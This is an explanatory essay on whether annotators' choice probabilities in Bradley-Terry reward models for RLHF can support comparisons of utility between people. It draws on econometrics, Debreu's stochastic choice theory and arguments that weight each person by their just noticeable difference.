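# Whether annotators' choice probabilities allow utility comparisons between people in reward models

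## How pairwise choices become a reward, and what comparing people's utility means

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score estimating how good people would find the response. Chatbot developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which steers a language model towards behaviour that people recognise as better but cannot spell out as a rule. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, and a statistical procedure turns many thousands of these choices into scores.

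Annotators disagree, but the procedure gives each response a single score, so some people's preferred answers rise and other people's fall. Weighing one person's gain against another's loss is an old problem in economics and philosophy called interpersonal comparison of utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is for someone. Many economists have held that choices cannot settle it, because Ann's and Ben's choices show what each of them prefers but don't put their utilities on one scale. Reward modelling reopens the question because its statistical model uses how reliably people choose as well as which response they prefer, and assumes that higher reliability reflects a larger difference in utility. If that assumption held across people, reliability might provide the common scale that economists lacked.

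### From labels to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the procedure in three steps. A developer first teaches a language model to follow instructions, then collects preference data and trains a reward model on them, and finally uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses score higher under the reward model.

To collect preference data, the developer samples two responses to each prompt, and an annotator marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. Some annotators also rate how much better the chosen response is, on a scale of five or eight points, but most teams discard this rating before training. Meta used it for Llama 2, adding a term to the training formula for the strength of each preference, but the Llama 3 team dropped the term after seeing diminishing improvements. Where several annotators label the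 same pair, many prominent projects keep only the majority's choice and treat the rest as noise, according to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. The usual training record is therefore a single bit that doesn't identify who supplied it or how strong their preference was.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r, for a prompt and response together. During training, the model scores both responses in each labelled pair and receives a penalty of −ln(logistic(r(chosen) − r(rejected))), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to between 0 and 1. The penalty is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2 points, and 2.13 if it trails by 2 points. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the total penalty over all pairs. This is maximum likelihood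 estimation, which looks for the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which made the method standard, used 33,000 prompts for this step.

In the last step, the language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A drift penalty keeps the language model close to where it started. According to Halpern and colleagues, at an idealised optimum the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(tilt × reward), where the tilt is larger when the drift penalty is weaker. With a large tilt, a small difference in reward between two responses can greatly change how often the model gives one rather than the other.

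RLHF is now only one part of this later training. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's book describes it alongside reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. In that account, preference data is used for language style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Two competent people can disagree about these qualities without either being mistaken.

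### Utility plus noise

The formula behind the penalty is the Bradley-Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. In its first form, each competitor has a positive strength, and the chance that one beats another is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths, so a player three times as strong as her opponent wins 75% of the time. If utility is defined as the logarithm of strength, the chance of winning is the logistic function of the difference between the two competitors' utilities.

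With people in place of tournaments, the model needs a story about why someone would ever choose the response she likes less. The random utility model supplies one. Each time annotator i looks at response A, her impression of it is u_i(A), her steady utility for it, plus an error; her impression of B is u_i(B) plus another error. She picks whichever impression is higher at that moment. Write the errors as s_i × e_A and s_i × e_B, where the noise scale s_i measures how large her errors tend to be. She then picks A whenever e_B − e_A is smaller than (u_i(A) − u_i(B)) / s_i. If the two errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, their difference follows the logistic curve exactly, and the result is

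P_i(A over B) = logistic((u_i(A) − u_i(B)) / s_i).

The scaled utility v_i is u_i / s_i. When v_i is the same for both responses, the annotator picks each with probability 50%. When v_i is higher for response A by 1, the annotator picks A with probability 73%, and this rises to 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3. Inverting the formula gives the difference v_i(A) − v_i(B) as the log-odds ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of choosing A. Adding the same constant to all of a person's utilities doesn't change their choice probabilities, which depend only on differences in utility.

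Most published versions of the formula have no s in them. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* shows where it went: this 2026 paper derives the Bradley-Terry model from a more general one and lists, among the assumptions, that the scale of the logistic distribution equals 1. For predicting one person's choices that is a harmless choice of unit. It becomes a substantive claim about people once somebody adds Ann's utilities to Ben's. Some statisticians do let annotators differ. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes extensions that drop the assumption of equally reliable comparisons, some of them with a factor that scales each annotator's influence on the fit. (Papers that include the noise scale often write its inverse as β and call it a temperature parameter. The same letter commonly stands for the strength of the drift penalty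 in the last step of RLHF, which has nothing to do with annotators.)

It is also unclear what u_i measures. A paid annotator is often not the person who will use the trained model. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course lists as open questions whether labels made at work carry over to end users and whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values. *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online textbook hosted at Stanford, adds that habit and fatigue can lead people to choose something they would not want on reflection. For now, we can assume that annotators are also users and that a higher u_i means a better outcome for i. These assumptions make it easier to infer welfare from choices, but comparing utility between people is still hard.

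### Ordinal and cardinal utility

Economists distinguish ordinal from cardinal utility. Ordinal utility gives only an order, so if Ann's utilities for three responses are 1, 2 and 3, then 1, 2 and 300 would describe her equally well. With cardinal utility, the sizes of the gaps also have meaning, so we can compare the step from the first response to the second with the step from the second to the third. The zero point and the unit are still arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) explains that cardinal utility in a reward model means a gap of 5 is worth exactly five improvements of 1. Star ratings don't meet this standard, since nobody gives five stars to mean that something is five times as good as a one-star item.

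In the Bradley-Terry model, choice probabilities depend on the size of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) illustrates this by multiplying every utility by 10. The ranking stays the same, but a gap of 0.3 becomes a gap of 3, and the predicted probability of choosing the higher-utility option rises from 57% to 95%. How consistently a person chooses between two options is therefore evidence about the size of her utility gap, provided that her noise scale stays constant.

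The older way to derive cardinal utility uses choices between gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose choices between lotteries obey a few consistency axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of a cardinal utility. If Ann gives up a sure middling outcome for an even chance of a good or a bad one, her utility gap between middling and good is larger than her gap between bad and middling. Lambert says RLHF relies on this theorem to justify a single reward number, and he thinks hardly any of its axioms hold for annotators, whose preferences drift and depend on framing. But annotators seldom choose between lotteries, and the size of the utility gaps inferred from their data comes from the noise in their choices.

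Either route yields a utility scale for one person. We can use it to compare Ann's utility differences with each other, but it isn't enough to compare them with Ben's.

### Comparing levels and comparing differences

Comparing people's utility can mean comparing levels, as in "Ann is better off than Ben", or differences, as in "Ann gains more than Ben loses". Neither comparison determines the other. A man in chronic pain may be worse off than his healthy neighbour whatever a chatbot tells either of them, yet which of two recipes it suggests may make less difference to his utility than to his neighbour's.

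Rules for deciding on behalf of a group differ in which of these comparisons they need.

| Rule | What it selects | What it needs about each person | What it needs between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | The response that more people prefer | An order | Nothing, beyond counting each person once |
| Utilitarian sum | The response with the highest total utility | Sizes of gaps | A shared unit for gaps; levels can stay unknown |
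| Maximin | The response under which the worst-off person does best | An order | A shared scale of levels; sizes of gaps can stay unknown |

A made-up example shows why. Suppose Ann's utility is 10 under response A and 7 under B, and Ben's is 2 under A and 4 under B. The sum is higher under A, by 12 to 11. Maximin picks B, because Ben is the worst-off person under both responses and he does better under B. If we add 20 to both of Ben's numbers, the sum is still one point higher under A, but maximin switches to A because Ann is now the worst-off person. If we double Ben's original numbers instead, the sum is higher under B, by 15 to 14. If we replace all four original numbers with their square roots, their order stays the same but the gaps between them change. Maximin still picks B, but the sum is now higher under B too. In every case, a vote is tied at one each.

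All three rules have supporters in work on reward models. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) takes the utilitarian sum as the proper target for a reward learned from differing users and justifies it with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi showed that if individuals and society both satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, if society treats people symmetrically, and if society is indifferent wherever individuals are, then social welfare must be the sum of individual utilities. But each person's utility still has its own unit, so the theorem alone does not establish how to add Ann's utility to Ben's. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points to MaxMin-RLHF as an explicitly egalitarian alternative. The voting rules in *Aggregation* use only rankings, and the chapter treats the choice among them as a value judgment because different rules can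 pick different winners from the same ballots.

Bradley-Terry data alone cannot support maximin. Adding 20 to Ben's utilities reversed the maximin ranking without changing any of his choice probabilities. Utility levels cancel out of the formula, so if choice probabilities allow any comparison between people, it will be unit comparability, which means comparing one person's utility gaps with another's, as a utilitarian needs to do.

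### Ann and Ben

Suppose Ann and Ben each see the same two responses, A and B, many times, mixed in with others so that they answer afresh. Ann chooses A 95% of the time, and Ben chooses B 70% of the time. If the language model has to favour one response for both of them, does A do more good in total?

Ann chooses A more consistently than Ben chooses B, so the choice seems to matter more to her. Ann's log-odds are ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 in favour of A, and Ben's are ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85 in favour of B. If these log-odds could be compared as utilities, Ann's gain from A would be about three and a half times Ben's loss, and a utilitarian should choose A with little hesitation.

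But 2.94 and 0.85 are gaps in scaled utility, u_i / s_i, and choices determine only that ratio. If Ben's noise scale were four times Ann's, perhaps because he labels late at night, the same percentages would mean that he loses more from A than she gains. Alternatively, a person's noise may be the right unit for measuring what matters to that person, in which case Ann does gain more than Ben loses. The percentages can't determine which reading is correct.

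Something like this pair turns up in real data. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video-generating models, had seven annotators compare clips and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to their votes. One annotator judged all 750 pairs twice, under separate accounts, and gave the same verdict on 673 of them (89.7%). Two different annotators agreed only 66.9% of the time on average (coin-flipping would give 50%). Someone who chooses like Ann would repeat her answer 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), and someone like Ben 58%. If all seven had shared one set of utilities and one level of noise, two different people would have agreed about as often as one person judging twice. They agreed less often, so either their tastes differed or some of them were noisier than the retested annotator. Because only one annotator was retested, the figures don't show which.

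A developer can train a reward model without answering the question about Ann and Ben, but will still act on an answer to it. If the developer pools 100 verdicts from each of them, A wins 95 + 30 = 125 of the 200, or 62.5%. A reward model fitted to this pair alone places A above B by ln(0.625 / 0.375) = 0.51. (With more responses in the data, the scores also depend on which rivals each response met, and in an idealised case they rank responses as the Borda count, an old voting rule, would.) This gap differs from Ann's, from Ben's and from the average of the two, which is 1.05 in favour of A. If the language model starts out producing A and B equally often, optimising it with a tilt of 5 raises the share of A to 93%, so Ben, who prefers B 70% of the time, sees it only 7% of the time.

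Ann's preference can outrank Ben's without anyone having decided that it should. Halpern and colleagues trace the problem to the standard method's assumption that annotators are interchangeable and that their conflicts are noisy readings of one shared truth. Where people do want different things, they argue, fitting one score aggregates their preferences and sets trade-offs between competing values while hiding how they were set. Rawat reaches a similar conclusion from economics. He argues that pooled comparisons estimate a score that reflects the sampling scheme and the loss function as well as the people, and that training a model against that score is not welfare analysis unless the reward has a structural interpretation, meaning an account of which feature of the annotators the number measures. For Ann and Ben, such an account would have to start with their two noise scales, which nobody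 has observed.

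## What choice probabilities identify about one annotator

We can compare the strengths of Ann's preferences without knowing her noise scale. Suppose she also sees a third response, C, and picks B over it 80% of the time. Her log-odds are 2.94 for A over B and 1.39 for B over C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each figure is a utility gap divided by her noise scale, so the noise scale cancels in their ratio. Her utility gap between A and B is therefore a little more than twice her gap between B and C.

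The model also predicts how often she will pick A over C, a choice she hasn't made yet. Utility gaps add up, so her log-odds for A over C should be 4.33, which means she should pick A 98.7% of the time. If she picks A only 90% of the time, the model is wrong about her, and her choices no longer support saying "twice as much".

### When a gap in utility means something

Many economists would object to "twice as much" even for one person. *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) splits the traditional doctrine, ordinalism, into three claims: utility only represents preferences, preferences only rank the options, and choices reveal only that ranking. Anyone who infers the size of a gap from Ann's percentages has to give up the third claim.

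Gerard Debreu's 1958 paper *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* gave conditions under which a person has a utility function u such that she picks A over B at least as reliably as C over D exactly when u(A) − u(B) is at least as large as u(C) − u(D). He did not assume that a logistic curve, or any other particular curve, relates utility gaps to choice probabilities. Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, states the two conditions that Debreu proved sufficient.

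Under the first condition, the quadruple condition, if Ann picks A over B at least as reliably as C over D, she must also pick A over C at least as reliably as B over D. This follows because u(A) − u(B) ≥ u(C) − u(D) can be rearranged into u(A) − u(C) ≥ u(B) − u(D). The second condition, solvability, requires that the set of options have no gaps. If Ann picks A over B 90% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, then for every percentage in between there must be some response that A beats exactly that often.

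If the options leave no gaps in utility, an observer can build a cardinal utility scale from a person's choice probabilities. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, call C a stochastic midpoint between A and B if the person picks A over C as often as C over B. C then lies halfway between A and B in utility. Finding the midpoint of each half gives quarters, and repeating this divides the interval as finely as the observer likes.

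Without a rich set of options, the order of the choice probabilities doesn't pin down the utilities. Suppose Ann sees three responses in pairs and picks A over C most reliably, A over B less so and B over C least. If u(A) is 1 and u(C) is 0, u(B) can be anything from 0 to a half without changing the order of the three probabilities. Annotation for reward models usually provides only two responses per prompt, which is too few for Debreu's construction. The quadruple condition is also hard to check across prompts, because annotators would have to compare an answer to one prompt with an answer to another. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proposes such comparisons, but to make training more effective. In ordinary reward modelling, the sizes of the gaps between utilities come from the logistic curve that the developer assumes.

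Comparisons between one annotator's utility gaps also depend on the decision to write the model in terms of differences. Baccelli and Mongin call a utility function "relatively cardinal" if its gaps have a fixed ratio only within a given format of representation. The Bradley-Terry model has two common formats, one using strengths and the other using their logarithms, and both predict the same choices. Suppose three responses have strengths 6, 3 and 1, so that the first beats the second two times in three and the second beats the third three times in four. The gap between the first two is larger on the strength scale (3 against 2), but the gap between the last two is larger on the log scale (1.10 against 0.69). Sun and colleagues call the strength "utility" and its logarithm, the reward, "log utility", whereas most work on reward models treats the reward itself as the utility.

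The utility gaps inferred from Ann's choice probabilities also need not match those she would reveal by choosing between gambles. Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* uses the same mathematical result to derive cardinal utility from gambles and from noisy choice, but that alone doesn't make the two scales agree for a given person. According to Ryan, John Dagsvik needed two further axioms in 2008 to obtain a single utility function that both determines the choice probabilities and satisfies expected utility.

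### Why the noise scale never shows

Debreu's theorem leaves the unit of utility open, and the Bradley-Terry formula shows where it goes. Take any positive number k, and multiply both annotator i's utilities and i's noise scale by it. Then

P_i(A over B) = logistic((k·u_i(A) − k·u_i(B)) / (k·s_i)) = logistic((u_i(A) − u_i(B)) / s_i).

The k cancels, so the choice probabilities don't change and maximum likelihood can't favour one value of k over another. A million more labels from annotator i would give a very precise estimate of the ratio u_i / s_i but no information about k. The same cancellation occurs in any function of (u_i(A) − u_i(B)) / s_i, so the proof doesn't depend on the logistic curve.

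The choice of k is harmless for one annotator, but two annotators each have their own k, and the ratio between them determines whose gain is larger. Here are four possibilities for Ann and Ben, with utility measured so that Ann's noise scale is 1.

| Ben's noise scale | Ann's gain from A | Ben's loss from A | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.94 | 0.85 | A |
| 2 | 2.94 | 1.69 | A |
| 4 | 2.94 | 3.39 | B |
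| 10 | 2.94 | 8.47 | B |

The totals are equal when Ben's noise scale is about three and a half times Ann's, and B is better when the ratio is higher. The choice probabilities are 95% and 70% in all four cases, so even unlimited data on Ann's and Ben's choices could not distinguish the cases.

Since each annotator's k can be any positive number, the choices are compatible with any set of positive weights on the annotators' gains and losses. The choices therefore determine which option has the higher total only if everyone prefers the same one. If even one person disagrees, some weights favour A and others favour B. One can fix the weights by using each person's noise as the unit, as the proposal to count just noticeable differences does, but the choices themselves give no reason to do so.

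### How econometricians fix the scale

Econometricians met this problem when they began to estimate utilities from choices such as driving or taking the train to work. Kenneth Train's textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* gives the standard treatment. The overall scale of utility has no effect on choice, so the analyst sets it by fixing the variance of the error. In logit models, such as Bradley-Terry, the usual value is π²/6, or about 1.64. Each estimated coefficient then measures how much a factor matters relative to the spread of the factors the analyst left out.

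Train illustrates this with a model of commuting in Chicago and Boston. The coefficients on cost and travel time are both about 50% larger in Boston, so their ratio is nearly the same in the two cities. He attributes the larger coefficients to unobserved factors varying less in Boston. But the estimates would look the same if Bostonians instead cared 50% more about both cost and time.

Like the econometricians, Sun and colleagues fold the size of the error into utility. They derive the Bradley-Terry formula for reward modelling with a constant for the size of the error, and remark that such constants can be "absorbed in the utility values". Their derivation uses the same constant for everybody, so absorbing it changes only the unit of utility. If each annotator has a different constant, absorbing them rescales each person's utility by a different amount. Adding the rescaled utilities then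 weights Ann's and Ben's utilities by the inverse of each person's noise.

In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test for comparing two datasets whose noise may differ. The analyst first checks whether the two sets of coefficients are proportional, so that multiplying one set by a single positive factor gives the other. If they are, the analyst can attribute the factor to noise and test whether it differs from 1. This gives an estimate of relative noise only if we assume that the two groups have the same underlying utilities. The test would work for two annotators who rank everything alike and differ only in how reliably they do so. It would not work for Ann and Ben, who prefer opposite responses, because no positive factor turns a gap of +2.94 into one of −0.85.

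Later researchers tried to estimate each person's noise scale as well as their tastes. Stephane Hess and John Rose argued in 2012 that these attempts were misguided. Models with a random noise scale are the ordinary random-taste models written with different parameters, and when they fit the data better, it is because they allow more flexible distributions of taste. Hess and Train reached a compatible result in 2017. Less noisy people have larger coefficients on everything, so differences in noise make the coefficients correlated. Real tastes can be correlated too, and none of the models they examined could separate the two sources. A model that attributes all of the correlation to noise will therefore treat some real differences in what people want as differences in reliability.

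### The information is in the mistakes

Making noise negligible, with better instructions, more time per comparison and more careful annotators, would not avoid the problem. It would produce a cleaner ranking but remove the evidence about the size of the utility gaps.

Suppose Ann's utilities for A, B and C are 3, 2 and 0, and her noise scale is 1. She picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, and an observer can work out from these figures that the second utility gap is twice the first. Suppose training then cuts her noise scale to 0.1. She now picks B over A once in about 22,000 comparisons and C over B once in about 485 million. In a dataset of ordinary size she makes no mistakes, and her record looks the same as that of an equally careful annotator with utilities of 3, 1 and 0. As the noise scale goes to zero, all her choice probabilities go to 0 or 1, and they identify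 only the order A, B, C.

Davidson and Marschak saw that applying the theory at this limit goes wrong. People always choose six cents over five and always choose a fortune over nothing, so if equal probabilities meant equal gaps in utility, the extra cent would be worth as much as the fortune. They quote an old rule from psychophysics (the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli) that differences people notice equally often are equal, unless people notice them always or never. Their own theory assumes that every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. They admit that people in real settings break this assumption and that they hadn't worked out how to do without it.

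Reward-model training has the same limit. The penalty for a correctly ordered pair is 0.0067 when the chosen response scores 5 points higher and 0.000045 when it scores 10 points higher. The penalty keeps falling as the gap grows but never reaches zero. If an annotator always chooses the same response from a pair, no finite gap fits best, so the gap in the finished model depends on when training stops and how the network links this pair's scores to those of other pairs.

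Even away from the limit, the estimated strength of a preference depends heavily on a few slips. If Ann judges A against B 100 times and picks B five times, the evidence of how strongly she prefers A, beyond the fact that she does, comes from those five choices. One fewer slip would raise her log-odds from 2.94 to 3.18, and one more would lower them to 2.75. Changing one of Ben's answers moves his log-odds by only 0.05. So the estimate is least precise for the strongest preferences. More repetitions would solve this problem, but not the problem of k.

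But annotators for reward models seldom repeat a comparison. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard training therefore has to infer the strength of a preference entirely from how the model generalises across comparisons. If Ann picks the shorter answer in 80 of 100 different pairs, the network treats these pairs roughly as repetitions and gives shortness a moderate advantage. Her choices are equally consistent with a fixed preference for brevity on 80 of those prompts and for detail on the other 20.

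Sun and colleagues give a version of the model in which each annotator has a fixed bias and answers deterministically. The randomness comes from drawing an annotator from the population, so a probability of 70% means that 70% of annotators would pick the response. Each annotator is at the zero-noise limit, where their choices reveal only a ranking, and the size of the fitted gap measures how the population divides.

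Kaufmann and colleagues use response times, in addition to choices, as evidence of preference strength, since people tend to answer faster when their preferences are stronger. Some people answer everything quickly, so the method ranks each annotator's response times only against that annotator's other times. In tests on synthetic data, it matched the accuracy of ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% as many comparisons. The method helps estimate the gaps within one person's scale, but because it never compares Ann's times with Ben's, it doesn't show how to convert between their scales.

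### The shape of the noise

Converting 95% to a gap of 2.94 requires the logistic curve. Thurstone's 1927 model assumes normally distributed errors, so it uses the normal curve, which gives Ann a gap of 1.64 and Ben a gap of 0.52. The two curves give gaps in different units, so only the ratios are comparable. Ann's gap is 3.5 times Ben's under the logistic curve but 3.1 times under the normal curve. If we somehow knew that Ben's noise scale was 3.3 times Ann's, A would have the higher total under the logistic curve and B would have it under the normal curve.

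The choice of curve also affects how strong one person's preferences are relative to each other. Suppose she picks A over B 99% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. The utility gap between A and B is then 2.1 times the gap between B and C under the logistic curve, but 1.8 times under the normal. She would pick C over A about once in 900 comparisons under the logistic model and about once in 6,500 under the normal, so data could in principle decide between them, but no annotation project asks one person to judge the same pair thousands of times.

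Both curves share a stronger assumption, that the noise is the same for every pair. *Time will tell* (2018) calls such models Fechnerian, after the psychophysicist Gustav Fechner, and defines them by the condition that the distribution of utility differences has the same shape for every pair and only shifts between pairs. Some pairs break this condition. Suppose two answers are identical except that one misspells a name. Ann picks the correct one nearly every time, though the difference hardly matters to her. Then she sees two long answers to a question about her pension. A great deal depends on which is better, but she picks the better one only 70% of the time because the answers differ in structure, tone and advice, which makes them hard to compare. A Fechnerian model would infer from her log-odds that the misspelling makes a much larger difference to her utility than the choice between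 the pension answers.

He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, object that the classic models, including Debreu's, ignore how differentiated the two options are. Their own model lets the degree of differentiation vary between pairs. Ryan, whose theorems concern models of Debreu's type, acknowledges the related problem that these models can't accommodate how rarely people choose a transparently worse option. Some flexibility of this kind seems necessary for text, where pairs range from near-duplicates to answers with nothing in common. But if the noise could vary freely from pair to pair, a utility gap of any size in the right direction would fit any choice percentage, and choices would again reveal only an order. He and Natenzon therefore have to restrict how differentiation varies to draw any conclusions about the gaps.

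### Whether a Bradley-Terry score exists at all

So far Ann's choices have fitted some set of scores, but they need not. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) ask when any scores could reproduce the record of which response won each comparison. Their condition is that every response can be given a positive strength so that, for each pair that annotators compare, the odds of one beating the other equal the ratio of their strengths.

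The condition implies that odds multiply. If A beats B by 4 to 1 and B beats C by 4 to 1, A must beat C by 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. An annotator might always rank A above B above C but hit the wrong key in one comparison out of five. She then picks the response she prefers 80% of the time in all three pairs. Her odds for A over C are 4 to 1, not 16 to 1, so no Bradley-Terry scores fit her choices, even though her preferences are consistent.

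A training program will return scores for her anyway. Pukdee and colleagues prove that minimising the usual penalty finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of mismatch between two distributions), averaged over pairs and weighted by how often each pair occurs in the data. If the three pairs occur equally often, the best fit for this annotator predicts 73%, 73% and 87%, with a gap of 1.94 between A and C. If A is compared with C ten times as often as each of the other pairs is compared, the fit shifts to 68%, 68% and 81%, and the gap falls to 1.47, although her behaviour is the same. When the model is wrong, the sizes of the gaps depend partly on which comparisons the developer chose to collect, even with a single annotator and unlimited data.

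A perfect fit doesn't guarantee that the scores are utilities either. Pukdee and colleagues show that a Bradley-Terry score always exists if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses come from two independent sources. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of the winning source's probability of producing it to the losing source's. They note that developers can arrange this deliberately by having one generator write good responses and another write bad ones. Such data fit the model exactly, but the score measures how the two generators differ. No person chose between the responses, so the score doesn't reflect anyone's utility or noise scale.

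## The view that choice noise supplies a common unit of utility

Ann's choices reveal her utility only as a multiple of her noise scale. Some economists would use that noise as the unit for comparing her with Ben. On their view, knowing that Ann chooses A 95% of the time and Ben chooses B 70% of the time is enough to decide between the two responses. Ann's gain from A is larger than Ben's loss when each is measured in the smallest differences that person can detect. A therefore does more good if the smallest detectable difference counts the same for everyone.

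### Edgeworth's unit of pleasure

The economist Francis Edgeworth wanted to apply calculus to utilitarianism, so he needed a unit of pleasure. Psychophysicists such as Fechner had measured sensations by counting the smallest changes a person could notice. Edgeworth's *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879) proposed doing the same for pleasure. His principle was that "Just-perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable". If Ann's pleasure is ten increments above zero and Ben's is five, one person enjoying Ann's pleasure counts as much as two people enjoying Ben's for the same length of time.

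Two years later Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics*, gave utility three dimensions: intensity, time and number of people. Time can be measured with a clock, and people can be counted. His unit of intensity was the just perceivable increment, though he admitted that these "atoms of pleasure" are hard to tell apart. He held that anyone who experiences one unit of intensity for one unit of time should "count for one".

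Edgeworth called the equality of the increments "a first principle incapable of proof", and likened it to the rule in probability theory that treats cases we can't distinguish as equally likely. At most, the analogy suggests that we might treat Ann's and Ben's smallest noticeable pleasures as equal while we have no evidence about whose is larger. We would have to reconsider if we learned that Ben was tired when he chose. Yee, in *Edgeworth’s Mathematization of Social Well-Being*, finds that Edgeworth's earlier book of 1877 also lacks an explicit argument for the comparability of pleasures and supports it only with examples. Henry Sidgwick, the leading utilitarian philosopher of the time, objected that experience could not verify it.

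### A threshold in place of an order

Edgeworth counted increments of pleasure, which only the person feeling them can observe. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) made it possible to count increments from people's choices. Economists had generally assumed that indifference is transitive, so that someone indifferent between x and y, and between y and z, is also indifferent between x and z. In Luce's famous counterexample, nobody can taste the difference between a cup of coffee with n grains of sugar and one with n + 1, whatever n is. If indifference were transitive, nobody would care how much sugar was in the cup, but people do care.

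Luce replaced the usual ordering with a semi-order. A person with a semi-order has a utility function u and a threshold δ (delta), and prefers x to y only when

u(x) − u(y) > δ.

A person's just noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest gap in utility between two options at which she prefers one to the other. Luce allowed the JND to vary with the level of utility. *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) uses the simpler version, in which the JND is constant.

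The threshold makes utility more than ordinal and, in Argenziano and Gilboa's words, "almost unique". Suppose y has exactly δ more utility than x. The person prefers an option to x if it is slightly better than y, but not if it is slightly worse, so her choices mark y as a boundary. Any other utility function that describes the same choices with the same δ must have the same boundary, so it must also rise by δ between x and y. Repeating the argument from y gives the next boundary, and so on up the scale.

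The number of steps between two options is therefore the same under all the admissible functions. If A is between four and five steps above B, and B is between one and two steps above C, then A beats B by more than B beats C. The functions can still differ in how utility rises within a single step. Counting steps also avoids Davidson and Marschak's problem with the extra cent and the fortune. People notice both every time, but many more steps lie between nothing and a fortune than between five cents and six.

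The unit can still be chosen freely for each person, as it could with the noise scale. Argenziano and Gilboa set everyone's threshold to 1, so that utility gaps are measured in just-noticeable differences (JNDs). They think it then makes sense to say that someone who prefers x by two JNDs has a stronger preference than someone who prefers y by one. They quote an opposing view from the economist Gareth Myles, who wrote in 2008 that assumptions such as unit comparability take "an increasing degree of pure faith".

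### Ng's majority axiom

Knowing who has the stronger preference in this sense doesn't yet settle which option to choose. In *Bentham or Bergson?*, Ng (1975) derived Edgeworth's rule from an axiom called the weak majority preference criterion. According to this axiom, if at least half of the population prefers x to y and nobody prefers y to x, then social welfare is higher under x. (Ng adds a small adjustment for populations with an odd number of people.) "Prefers" here means that the utility gap exceeds the person's JND. The axiom is much weaker than majority rule because it doesn't apply if even one person noticeably prefers y.

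It still implies that everyone's JND has equal weight. Suppose Ann and Ben each become better off by an amount just too small for them to notice, while Cara and Dev each become worse off by an amount just too small for them to notice. If the gains were slightly larger, Ann and Ben would notice an improvement and nobody would notice a loss, so welfare would rise. If the losses were slightly larger instead, welfare would fall. If welfare varies smoothly with people's utilities, the original change must therefore leave it the same.

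A second change of the same size makes Ann and Cara better off and Ben and Dev worse off. Welfare again stays the same. Ben and Cara are now back where they began, Ann is two JNDs better off, and Dev is two JNDs worse off. The same argument works for any two people and any starting point, so moving two JNDs from one person to another never changes social welfare. Social welfare must therefore depend only on the total number of JNDs.

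### One person, one just noticeable difference

Argenziano and Gilboa derive the same total from an axiom about one person at a time. In their model, an allocation gives each person a bundle of goods, and each person has a semi-order over their own bundles. "Society", meaning whoever ranks the allocations, has a semi-order over allocations with a threshold δ_0, so it also disregards some differences as "too close to be worth worrying about".

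Their Consistency axiom covers cases where only person i's bundle changes. It requires society to prefer the new allocation if and only if i prefers the new bundle, so society must register a change exactly when i notices it. If all the thresholds were zero, the axiom would only require society to follow the one person affected. The axiom's name does not refer to how consistently an annotator answers.

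Theorem 1 states that the Consistency axiom holds exactly when social utility is a continuous, strictly increasing function of individual utilities and takes the form

u_0(x) = c + Σ_i (δ_0 / δ_i) · u_i(x_i)

on every "JND-grid", a set of allocations that differ for each person by whole numbers of JNDs. Each person's welfare weight is therefore the inverse of their JND. (The paper's abstract describes the weights as proportional to JNDs, but the theorem divides by them.)

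Raising Ann's utility by exactly one JND puts her at the threshold of noticing the change. By the axiom, society must then be at its own threshold, so social utility rises by δ_0. Raising Ben's utility by one JND has the same effect, whatever Ann has, so social utility is a count of JNDs.

The argument depends mostly on the requirement that society ignore changes the affected person can't notice. Suppose we triple Ann's weight. Society still registers every improvement she notices, but it also registers changes of half a JND, which she doesn't notice. An axiom that only required society to follow noticed improvements would permit this extra weight, as well as social welfare functions that aren't sums.

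Argenziano and Gilboa summarise their principle as "one person, one jnd" and think it explains some common moral judgments. A disabled driver notices every extra hundred metres between the car park and the door, but another driver may not, so the nearer space creates more JNDs for the disabled driver. Someone with nothing to eat notices a dollar's worth of bread, while someone who consumes $500 a day would hardly notice one dollar more. Progressive taxation then follows from facts about perception and the premise that JNDs count equally, without a separate moral premise about rich and poor.

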